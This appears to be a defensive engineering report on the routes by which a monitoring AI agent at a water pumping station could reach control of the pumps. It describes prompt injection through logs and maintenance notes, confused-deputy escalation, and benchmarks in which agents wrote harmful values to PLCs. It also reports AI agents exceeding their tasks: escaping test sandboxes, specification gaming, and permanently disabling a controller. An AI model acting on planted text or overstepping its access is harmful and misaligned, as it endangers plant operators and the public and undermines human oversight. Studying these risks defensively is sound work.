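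Someone can change that setting, as with the third-party package for Ignition. The connector's other check would then offer little protection, because it rejects only values that don't fit in a 16-bit register, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. A request to set a pump's speed to zero would pass.

Xavier and colleagues' simulated OPC UA plant has eight read-only sensor variables, six writable actuator variables and five callable methods. An engineer who inventoried only the writable variables would miss the methods, which might include the quickest way to change the plant.

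A product's description can be equally misleading. Conare's *OPC UA MCP Server* describes a connector that links agents to industrial systems "for real-time monitoring", then lists writing values to devices among its features. A tool for diagnosing PLC communications on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, disables its functions for writing to the PLC and sending raw messages by default, but its tools also include a proxy that relays traffic between the supervisory computer and the real PLC. Starting the proxy writes no values, but if the plant's traffic came to depend on it and it crashed, the operator would lose contact with the pumps.

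Calls with side effects like this are easy to overlook because their names often sound harmless. A function that fetches alarms might also acknowledge them, which would silence the siren in the control room. A database tool that accepts any query might run one that deletes a month of readings. Even a call that only reads takes up some of the PLC's communication time, so an agent that polls an old controller too often can delay the operator's messages. The engineer should find out what each call changes, preferably by trying it on test equipment.

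General code execution is the broadest tool. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Roy Kok, a marketing manager for the SCADA software GENESIS, says an AI assistant can use the software's programming interfaces, including the scripting language PowerShell, to build applications automatically. That could save an engineer days of work on a new screen. If a monitoring agent had the same interfaces, it could do things that its other tools don't allow.

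The timing of permission checks also matters. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up. If an administrator withdraws a permission at noon, an agent that started at eight may still be using it in the evening.

### Text that turns the agent into a confused deputy

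Prompt injection requires text, and a plant has plenty of it in alarm messages, maintenance notes, device names and equipment manuals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as an observation channel that an adversary can write to. The text description attached to a tag can contain an instruction, while a numeric reading from the same tag, such as 62, can mislead an agent but can't instruct it.

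An outsider may not need an account to add text to the agent's prompt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies language models that analyse security logs, notes that the logs record usernames from login attempts and other fields that an attacker chooses. If the station has a remote-access page and the agent reads its log, a stranger can write part of the prompt by failing to log in. Attackers can also use documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests instructions hidden in the material that industrial AI systems work from. In one of its tasks, a model draws up work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, which is close to the job of the station's agent.

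Planted text can steer an agent without looking like an order. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) studies agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. The attacker has no privileged access but can cause errors that the system logs together with text the attacker supplied. That text gives a false explanation and a plausible remedy, such as returning to an older version of a database program with a known security hole. The agent then recommends or applies the remedy as the solution to its task. A similar note at the station might attribute a real low-flow alarm to a faulty sensor.

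An agent that acts on such text with its own rights is a confused deputy, a trusted program induced to use its rights for someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, cited in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026). Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to the directory that held a computer's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

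*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version in a smart home, where one agent serves both the owner and the guests. Guests may leave messages but may not open the front door. In one test, the agent receives the owner's request to read the guests' messages together with an attacker's instruction to open the door. The agent has permission to open the door, although the attacker does not.

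A claim that an action was approved is also just text if it appears where anyone could have written it. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks avoid acting when the only authorisation is in untrusted material such as a ticket or a log. At the station, the words "approved by the shift supervisor" in a maintenance note should not count as authorisation until the supervisor confirms the approval through a channel the note's writer can't access.

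Filtering helps with some of this material. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it, and it blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at its job. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure and on text from users mattering little when diagnosing a server fault. Tag values and alarm codes have a similar structure, so a plant could filter them strictly. Maintenance notes are harder to filter because the agent needs free text such as "bearing noisy since Tuesday" as evidence.

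An attacker who plants text to manipulate the agent can affect a pump only if the agent can send commands, or if a person or another system acts on its output. Otherwise, the worst result is a false report. When one of these routes is open, the attacker can choose when the agent uses it. Closing the routes therefore protects the pumps better than trying to recognise every malicious sentence.

### Programs that act on the agent's output

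Suppose the agent gives each pump a daily health score, and someone asks to see the scores on the SCADA screen. The agent's software now writes two harmless-looking tags. A year later, a contractor protects the pumps by adding a quick script to the SCADA server that stops any pump with a score below 20. Nobody has changed the agent, but it can now stop a pump by giving it a low score. An engineer who reviewed only the agent would miss this, so the procedure follows each output past its first recipient.

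Some organisations build this kind of delegation on purpose. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft manages network equipment across hundreds of data centres. The AI agents can't write to the equipment. When an agent identifies a remedy, it hands the work to a playbook, a fixed procedure that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook has its own write permission. The company recorded no unauthorised writes in eight months, which is encouraging, although this was cloud equipment and not a plant. Playbooks restrict which changes an agent can cause, but an agent that selects the wrong playbook still causes a change. An agent that can trigger a playbook therefore does not have read-only access by the definition used here.

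Their table of permissions contains a less obvious route. Under it, agents cannot write to network devices or core systems, but they can write to some telemetry and software-operations systems, subject to separate rules for each tool. This permission may be harmless on its own, but it becomes a route to control if another program acts on what the agent writes, as the script at the station did with the health score.

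Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully solve the problem of trust between agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. ASD's ACSC describes how this can go wrong even without an attacker, when one agent invents a result and later agents accept it as true. An attacker may only need to compromise the least protected agent to affect the others.

Agents can also combine their permissions. Ji and colleagues recall a known problem on Android phones, where two apps together can do something that neither could do alone. Similarly, in a plant, one agent might save files to a shared folder while another runs scripts from it. Reviewers who assess each agent separately could reasonably approve both, so the diagram has to show them together.

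If a utility does want automatic responses, a fixed program can check the agent's proposals before any action is taken. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose responses to attacks on small network gateways. A conventional program then selects from a catalogue of ten responses and rejects combinations that conflict or need too much computing power. Manipulated data can change which responses the agents propose, but it can't add new ones to the catalogue. A plant would need further checks, because a response in the catalogue could still be wrong at the time, such as stopping pump 2 while pump 1 is out for repair.

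### Steps the agent takes on its own

An agent can cause trouble by doing its job too thoroughly. An engineer might confirm that a bearing is worn by changing the pump's speed and seeing whether the vibration changes with it. An agent instructed to be sure of its diagnosis could think of the same test. If it has a way to set the speed, only its instructions and judgement would keep it from running that test.

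Obstacles can have the same effect. If the copy of the historian is unavailable for an afternoon, an agent with a scripting tool might look for the readings elsewhere. It might find the SCADA server's web page, or a configuration file that contains an operator's login. Each step would make sense as a way to finish the report, although nobody intended the agent to have that access.

Malik and colleagues observed a simpler version in practice, in which their agents regularly tried to call tools outside their permitted set because the models hallucinated capabilities. The system blocked all 47 escalation attempts that it detected. The partner agencies led by ASD's ACSC give the example of an agent told to keep a computer running as much as possible, which disables security updates because they require restarts. This is called specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated goal in a way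 that defeats its purpose.

In their security analysis, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an adversary's input prompts them to. That assumption keeps the study manageable, but Malik and colleagues' experience suggests that plant owners shouldn't adopt it.

Their formal definition is still useful here. For a user's request q, T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, and an agent escalates if it takes any action τ outside that set (τ ∉ T_q). Usually nobody knows T_q in advance, since an agent may have good reasons to read an unexpected tag. However, an engineer does know that T_q never contains a control command when the agent's job is monitoring. A system can therefore refuse all control commands without working out what the agent is trying to do.

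Ji and colleagues, however, count only actions, so by their definition an agent with an operator's login has not escalated until it takes an unnecessary action. In this report, having the login is enough to count as escalation.

### People who carry out bad advice

An operator can send any command that the SCADA screen offers, so an agent has an indirect route to the equipment if the operator always follows its advice. Suppose the station's agent recommends switching from pump 2 to pump 1 because pump 2 has a worn bearing. The agent is right about the bearing, but a technician has closed the valve behind pump 1 for a repair, and no sensor reports the valve's position. If the operator switches without checking, the station loses its flow and pump 1 may overheat, even though nobody attacked the system and every reading the agent used was correct.

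CISA warns that staff may misinterpret AI output and take the wrong action, and an attacker can exploit this. In the attack Pasquini and colleagues describe, the attacker makes the false remedy resemble a common, valid one so that the attack also works on systems where a person reviews the agent's proposals. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice, because the summary may repeat the planted explanation. It is safer for the operator to check a source independent of the agent, such as the SCADA screen or the pump itself.

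Other people belong on the diagram too. A technician who follows the agent's work order might switch off a pump by hand, which no network control would detect. An administrator might widen the agent's access after it reports, perhaps accurately, that it couldn't finish an analysis because it lacked permissions.

### Mistakes and attackers

Of these routes, only deliberate prompt injection always needs an attacker. The others can start with a wrong setting, a forgotten script, a mistaken tool call or a hurried operator, though an attacker can use them too. Prompt injection can also happen by accident. Maintenance notes contain many instructions written for technicians, such as "Stop pump 2 before greasing the bearing", and an agent that can stop pumps might treat one as an instruction to itself.

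The distinction matters because engineers can estimate how often mistakes happen. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, one call in 100,000 is a mistaken write, and a connection that accepts writes is open. Over a year of 365,000 calls, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken write is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^365,000 ≈ 97%

Even if the chance of a mistaken write seems negligible for a single call, one is almost certain within a year. It might change nothing important, since the PLC may overwrite the value within milliseconds, but it might also change a setpoint.

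The same calculation doesn't work for attackers, who can study the kind of text that affects the agent, try again after each failure and wait for a heatwave, when the station needs both pumps. A month of tests on ordinary data would provide almost no information about the risk of an attack. Closing the connection deals with both problems because it prevents the write, whatever caused the request.

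### The routes at the pumping station

Suppose an engineer applies the procedure to the station shortly before the agent goes into service. On paper, the agent runs on the office network and reads a copy of the historian's data kept in the buffer network between office and plant. It can also search the maintenance log and the pump manuals, draw charts and send work orders to the maintenance-planning software.

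The list of what the agent can reach unexpectedly includes a connector for live readings from the SCADA server. An integrator installed it during a trial last spring, and both the connector and its firewall rule are still there. A setting disables the connector's write functions. The charting tool can also do more than expected. It runs any script the agent gives it, on a computer that can use the same firewall rule. A script could therefore contact the SCADA server without using the connector, and the connector's setting would not restrict it.

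Next, the engineer looks at the text the agent reads. Outside contractors can write in the maintenance log, and the pump manuals come from a supplier's website. Neither the contractors nor the supplier can change the plant directly, but their text can influence the agent, which currently has a way to reach the SCADA server.

Anyone who traces the agent's output will find the script that stops a pump when its health score falls below 20. They will also find the planning software, which automatically books a contractor for any work order the agent marks as urgent. The contractor switches the pump off by hand before starting work, so a false work order could take a healthy pump out of service without any message reaching the PLC.

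The engineer then looks for safeguards that close several routes at once. Removing the firewall rule cuts off both the connector and the charting tool. A one-way link out of the plant would do this more reliably and also stop the health score from returning to the SCADA server. The utility could show the score on a separate screen instead. Neither removing the rule nor adding the link affects the contractor's visit, because the work order stays on the office network. To close that route, a person at the station has to confirm the fault before the planning software books anyone.

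Some bad advice will still get through. The last protection against it is an interlock, a mechanism separate from ordinary commands that blocks or stops an unsafe action. For example, a float switch wired to cut the pumps' power when the tank is nearly full works the same way whether the wrong command came from an agent, an attacker or a tired operator. It protects against an overflow but not against an empty tank, so each hazard needs its own protection.

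| Route | Precondition at the station | What can start it | Safeguard that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The agent's computer can connect to the SCADA server or the PLC | Mistake or attacker | A one-way link out of the plant, with no other way in |
| Tools | The connector has write functions, and the charting tool runs any script | Mistake or attacker | Removal of both tools, and an allowlist that refuses every request not on it |
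| Manipulation | Outsiders can write text that the agent reads, and another route is open | Usually an attacker | Closure of the other routes; filtering only makes manipulation less likely |
| Delegation | A script stops pumps on a low score, and software books contractors automatically | Mistake or attacker | Removal of the script, and confirmation by a person before any booking |
| The agent's initiative | The agent can find a connection or login that its task does not need | No attacker needed | Blocked connections, and a separate account with no right to write |
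| People | An operator or technician acts on advice without checking it | Mistake or attacker | A check against independent evidence, with interlocks for the hazards that remain |

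## Judging how readily agents take such routes

An engineer who has found a route from reading to commanding still needs to know how likely an agent is to use it. The risk depends on whether the agent tries to send a command, whether the equipment accepts it, and whether the command causes harm. Researchers have measured in the laboratory what happens once an agent tries. They are much less certain how often a monitoring agent would try, and most of the evidence on that comes from other kinds of software.

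### From a reachable controller to physical harm

The most detailed measurements come from PLCBench, the August 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues. They connected four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to computer simulations of a water tank, a heater, a tank with linked level and temperature, and four connected tanks. The PLCs were physical devices running real control programs.

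At the start of each run, the agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds. It was not told which protocol the PLC used, where the PLC stored its setpoints or how the control program worked. It could write and run its own programs and check the state of the process. Each run was limited to an hour and 100 actions. Five language models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, for a total of 240 runs.

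A program scored the runs by fixed rules, using network recordings and the simulation's log. It ignored what the agents claimed to have achieved.

| Stage reached | Runs | Share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the service through which the PLC communicates | 191 | 79.6% |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 | 59.2% |
| Made a write that the PLC accepted | 141 | 58.8% |
| Wrote to a value that mattered to the process | 137 | 57.1% |
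| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 47.9% |
| Held the full hazardous state for 30 seconds | 75 | 31.3% |

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 reached the hazardous state in 38 of its 48 runs (79.2%), while the other four models did so in 5 to 15 runs each. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but in all three attempts on only nine. Its result is more useful for a risk assessment than the average across models, because an attacker can choose the best model available and a supplier may upgrade the one a utility already uses.

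An unfamiliar protocol can delay an agent, but it is not an access control. In 98 runs the agent never read any data, almost always because it could not work out how to communicate with the PLC. Agents obtained a valid read in 118 of 120 runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two, which use different protocols. GPT 5.5 accounted for 16 of those 24 successes, in 24 runs. When Zhou and colleagues used a software PLC that communicated over Modbus, all 60 runs got as far as a write that mattered to the process.

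Another 62 runs failed after the agent had written to a relevant value. The control program could correct the change, or a protective function could intervene. The four connected tanks were hardest, because the agent had to overfill one while keeping another at a normal level. Only 11 of the 33 runs with a relevant write succeeded there, compared with 25 of 34 on the single tank. The single tank's program forced it to drain at 90%, but a level just below that limit could still be harmful. These obstacles rarely stopped GPT 5.5, which reached the hazardous state in 38 of its 40 runs with a relevant write.

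### Why 141 of 142 matters

Once an agent could read data from a PLC, it almost always managed to write to it as well. The number that succeeded fell by only one between those two stages, but would have dropped sharply if writing had needed a separate permission that the agents lacked. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately made the PLCs writable, and they conclude that little separation remained between reading data and changing the process. A plant that grants this kind of connection as monitoring access is relying on the agent not to write.

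The 99% figure comes from agents that were ordered to cause harm and could do so only by changing something, so it doesn't show how likely a monitoring agent with read access is to write. The prompt also told the agents that they were in an authorised test facility, that the task was achievable and that they should not give up after a recoverable error. The test did not include operators who might step in, equipment that could break, or defences such as a connection that blocks writes.

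A simple formula separates what PLCBench measured from what it assumed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(accepted write | attempt) × P(harm | accepted write)

The vertical bar means "given". The prompt made an attempt almost certain, so the first factor was close to 1. The second was 141/240, or 58.8%, and the third was 75/141, or 53.2%. Multiplying them gives the overall 31.3%.

The first factor should be far smaller for a monitoring agent, though nobody has measured it well. The other two depend mainly on the plant and the model, so the agent's harmless job description doesn't lower them. If the plant reliably blocks every write from the agent, the second factor is zero and the engineer doesn't need to estimate the first.

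### Telemetry makes control more effective

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents did better with more information about the process. They repeated 90 of the runs, covering two PLCs and three processes, and gave the agents additional measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. Among runs with a relevant write, the success rate rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). A rough calculation that treats the runs as independent puts the increase between 5 and 34 percentage points, which suggests that the information helped but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

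All of the improvement came from the weaker models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs both with and without the detailed telemetry, while the other four models together went from 20 successes in 72 runs without it to 39 with it. The telemetry partly made up for what those models could not work out themselves.

A monitoring agent may need some of the same information to do its job, which is harmless as long as the agent cannot write. But if a later configuration change opens a connection, the agent will already have the data that made other agents better at causing harm. An intruder who steals the data gains the same advantage. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators keep their detailed telemetry but never automatically grant write permission along with access to it.

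### Larger plants and newer models

PLCBench began with an agent that could already reach a PLC. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence and technology contractor, tested agents that started further away and published its findings on 6 October 2026. Its isolated laboratory represented a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices in separate network zones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The equipment included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robot arm. The models received the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

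The models met all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the models found a robot arm and moved it within minutes.

The result most relevant to monitoring access is that the SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the models had identified. An agent that took over the gateway could send commands to all of them and change what operators saw. The models took over a control-room display, but Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that the tests did not prove that false process readings had deceived a real operator.

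Firewalls, network separation and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one test. The models often found another method, so these defences mostly just delayed them, which helps only if someone notices the attempt and responds.

Booz Allen chose the objectives and did not name the models, and nobody has independently replicated the tests. The models succeeded in all eight chosen scenarios, but that doesn't establish a success rate for other plants. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so a plant with better passwords would have been harder to attack. A person also approved each exploit and each action with a physical effect, so the tests show what agents can do with a supervisor's approval and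 provide little evidence about what they would do without a supervisor.

Newer models have overtaken those in PLCBench. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

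No security staff were watching the network, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test also used an office network, so the result doesn't directly measure skill with PLCs. Still, results went from no successes to complete success between two generations of models, so it would be unwise to treat PLCBench's 79.2% as the upper limit for current models.

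Agents also do better when they can use more computing or take more actions. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose as the models used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 had succeeded in 28 runs after 50 actions and in 38 after 100, and an agent that monitors a plant all year can take far more actions than that.

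### A controller destroyed by mistake

An agent can also damage equipment while trying to do something else. In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an experiment in which its researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to adapt a known attack from one PLC model to a similar one. The agent succeeded, but a researcher had to correct false leads and supply technical details. Forescout's head of research, Daniel dos Santos, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agent needed help with both what to exploit and how to exploit it. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage.

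The researchers then asked the agent to extend the attack program so that they could control the PLC remotely. While testing a new version, the agent permanently disabled the PLC. The researchers had not asked for this, and they could not control a disabled PLC.

This is weak evidence that agents can attack PLCs by themselves. It involved one device and two models that are no longer the latest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Forescout accepts that the researcher might have done the same work faster and more cheaply without AI. It is better evidence about agents' mistakes. Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack a controller.

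The agent at the pumping station could make a similar mistake if it tried unfamiliar requests on the PLC to recover missing readings. It might crash the controller without changing a setpoint, and the utility would have to run the pumps by hand until someone repaired or replaced the controller.

### What an attacker's agent did at a water utility

Attackers have already used AI to look for a way into a real plant. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data it collected.

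In January 2026, after breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that linked plant systems to office IT and identified it as a possible way into the plant, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT). Claude then ran an automated search for the server's password. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the plant's control systems.

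A monitoring agent might use a server like this as its data source. The server passed plant data to office users, and its web interface offered both monitoring and control behind a single password. Attempts to guess that password failed, but guessing would have been unnecessary if someone had saved a login in a monitoring agent's configuration.

Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-generated scripts. The files are good evidence of what this attacker tried, but a single case can't show how often such attempts succeed. Dragos says it does not currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. It judged that the models contributed no new techniques specific to operational technology, but greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target.

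A vendor study shows a similar gap between planning an attack and carrying it out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the security company Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models. The three best, it says, produced workable plans against water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the models did not have. In Monterrey, Claude chose a sensible target but could not log in.

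### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

In all of these cases a person had asked for an attack. A utility also needs to know whether an agent with an ordinary job would go beyond it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses one of the clearest recent examples, which ABC News reported on 10 August. An AI assistant using a gym's booking system reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It achieved what its user wanted, but the user had not explicitly approved that method, and the assistant could not undo what it had done.

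ASD uses the case to illustrate specification gaming. The assistant treated the gym's rules and the other customer as obstacles to a booking. The station's agent might similarly treat an unavailable historian as an obstacle to its report.

More serious incidents occurred at AI companies in 2026. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

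Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The connector that an integrator left behind at the pumping station after a trial is a comparable weakness.

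A utility shouldn't use one in 23,500 as its own estimate. Anthropic's models were doing security exercises in which the task was to break into a computer, which gave them a reason to attack systems that a monitoring agent doesn't have. But the count includes only runs that reached outside organisations' systems, so it would leave out an agent that only tried a login it should not have used. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

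Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER magazine that infrastructure operators should treat the incidents as near misses. That seems right. Operators investigate a near miss because the same failure could recur with worse results, even when they can't calculate how often.

The closest evidence from working infrastructure is milder. Malik and colleagues recorded blocked tool calls at Microsoft from agents that had no harmful goal.

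### Whether it has happened in a live plant

None of these sources reports a monitoring agent issuing a control command in live infrastructure. The gym's assistant was deployed to make bookings, the AI companies' models were doing security exercises, and Claude was working for an intruder in Monterrey. Attackers disrupted water utilities in several US states during 2026 and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but Help Net Security noted in its report on the Booz Allen tests that nobody had publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

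The absence of a reported case is only mildly reassuring. Most agents in industry still only observe and advise, so relatively few have had the opportunity. A mistaken write could also go unnoticed because the PLC may overwrite it within milliseconds. If a log records only the SCADA server's name, it would not show whether an operator or an agent caused the write. A utility that discovered such a write but suffered no damage would have little reason to publicise it.

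### How far instructions and training help

Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, and owners can add instructions such as "never change a setting". Both measures probably reduce the number of attempts, but available tests show they are unreliable when the harm is physical.

PLCBench counted a refusal as a failed run, so its results put an upper limit on how often the models refused. On the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, agents found the PLC's communication service in 119 of 120 runs. The model can have refused to start in at most one of those 120 runs, even though the prompt openly asked for an overfull tank or an overheated process. The prompt truthfully described the facility as an authorised test site, but an agent may have no independent way to check such a statement.

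A September 2026 test by the company Robocurve gave a similar result with robot arms. Its researchers asked models to do five dangerous tasks, including putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the 80 other requests. GPT-6 Astra refused two of its 100. The two models attempted the other four tasks in 158 of 160 trials.

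The doll task was the only one with a human-like target and the only one that named a violent act, so the test can't show which of the two led to the refusals. Either way, the refusals occurred mostly where the harm was most obvious. But a harmful control command usually looks ordinary, such as stopping pump 2 when the model has no information that pump 1 is out for repair.

Refusals can also disappear when the model changes. In a separate comparison by Booz Allen, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version of it tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the company concluded that how well such guardrails work depends on context and configuration. A utility that sees one version of an agent refuse a task in testing cannot assume that the next version will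 also refuse.

A commercial product with its protections in place should behave better than the tested models, because OpenAI's were working under reduced safeguards and AISI had switched safeguards off. A monitoring agent also has little reason to send a command on a normal day, and with a clear prompt it may well run for months without trying to.

Good instructions are easy to write, so every agent should have them. The most useful ones may explain what to do when the agent gets stuck. An agent has less reason to look for another source if it is told to report missing readings and stop, and more reason if it is told to find them whatever it takes. PLCBench prompted its agents to keep trying after errors, which helps when testing what they can do but is risky in a plant.

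In the earlier example, an agent that made a mistaken write in one of every 100,000 tool calls had a 97% chance of making at least one in a year. Suppose that training and instructions make the mistake a hundred times rarer, or one in 10 million calls. For one station, the chance over a year becomes:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^365,000 ≈ 3.6%

That is a large improvement. But if a utility runs the same agent at 100 stations, the agents make a total of 36.5 million calls a year, and the chance of at least one mistaken write is back to about 97%.

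Confirming this reliability by testing is as hard as it is for safety certification. The utility would need about 30 million test calls without a mistaken write, which would take 82 years at one station's rate. It could run the calls much faster on a simulated plant, but the result would hold only for the conditions simulated.

The engineer can therefore record the agent's instructions and training in the station's risk assessment as reasons to expect fewer attempts. But a route should stay marked as open if instructions and training are its only protection.

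## Building a data path that carries nothing back

An engineer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's restraint can change how readings leave the plant. The table lists four designs, from strongest to weakest, and how each would handle a request to stop pump 2.

| Design | Where the agent's request ends | What can still enter the plant over this path | What would let a command through |
|---|---|---|---|
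| Data diode | At a copy of the historian outside the plant | Nothing | Only some other connection |
| Historian copy in a buffer network, filled by outgoing transfers | At the copy | Replies from the copy's server | A takeover of that server, plus a flaw in the plant's sending program or a changed firewall rule |
| Firewall that permits only outgoing connections | At the agent's own server, which a plant computer contacts | Replies from the agent's server | A plant program that acts on those replies, or a changed firewall rule |
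| Direct connection with read rights | At the SCADA server or the PLC | Any request the agent sends | One wrong permission, or a protocol with no permissions |

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic network device has both a light transmitter and a light receiver. *Unidirectional Security Gateways*, a 2013 conference paper by Ginter, describes a pair of boxes that separate the two. The box on the plant's side has only a transmitter, and the box outside has only a receiver. A stolen password or a wrong setting can't reverse the flow of data, because the outer box has no hardware for sending light and the inner box has none for detecting it.

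In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a diode from two ordinary fibre converters and an optical splitter, and covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape. The sending converter would not work without incoming light, so the splitter fed some of the converter's own light back to it.

The hardware alone is not much use, because most software expects an answer. TCP, the protocol beneath most network traffic, requires the receiver to acknowledge what arrives. Suppliers therefore add a program on each side that handles the two-way exchange locally. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* glossary entry uses that name for the whole combination of one-way hardware and software. At the station, a tank reading would travel like this:

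1. A sending program inside the plant queries the historian, like any other user of the database.
2. It packs the new values into numbered packets and passes them to the transmitter.
3. The light carries the packets to the receiver.
4. A receiving program in the buffer network inserts the values into a second historian, the replica.
5. The monitoring agent queries the replica and gets the tag name, the time and the value 62.

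If the agent tries to set pump 2's speed to zero, the request stops at the replica. The replica might reject the request or store a zero, but the pump keeps running because nothing in the plant reads the replica. A false zero could still mislead the maintenance team, so the agent should have read-only permission on the replica too.

Some equipment has no database to copy. For a Modbus device such as a PLC, Ginter describes a sending program that reads all of the device's values and a receiving program that answers Modbus queries as if it were the device. Monitoring software written for the device can then query the receiving program instead.

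The diode protects only what is behind it. NIST's example puts a diode between levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model, where it shields the controllers and the SCADA server from problems at higher levels. At the station, a diode in that position would leave the historian exposed. Placing it between the historian and the buffer network protects the historian too, which is why the station needs a replica.

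### How much data crosses, and how much gets lost

The station records 400 samples a second. Each fits in 16 bytes, for example 8 for the time, 4 for the tag's number and 4 for the value. With 8 bits to a byte, the flow is:

400 × 16 × 8 = 51,200 bits per second, or about 51 kilobits per second

Story and den Besten's diode used gigabit equipment, which has nearly 20,000 times the capacity the station's readings need. Bandwidth matters only on a slow link, such as an old 64-kilobit line, where the readings would take up 80% of the capacity. That is the ceiling CISA sets for data collection in its fictional generator example.

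Lost data is a bigger concern. The receiving program can see from the packet numbers that something is missing, but it has no way to request it again. If 0.1% of samples disappear at random, the daily loss is:

34,560,000 × 0.001 = 34,560 samples

The usual remedy is to send everything more than once. With two copies, a sample is lost only if both copies disappear. If losses are independent, that leaves:

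34,560,000 × 0.001² ≈ 35 samples

The flow doubles to about 102 kilobits per second, which is still tiny.

Real losses are not independent. In Story and den Besten's baseline tests on Linux, 99.99% of the loss occurred because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Packets were lost in clusters, so a second copy sent immediately after the first could easily be lost too. Their own program sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block, and none of its 40,000 transfers on Linux failed. Loss from causes other than buffer overflow was about one packet in 50 million, so 0.1% is a pessimistic figure for a well-configured link. Configuration matters, though. Netcat, a common general-purpose program, completed only 93.89% of its transfers over the same diode.

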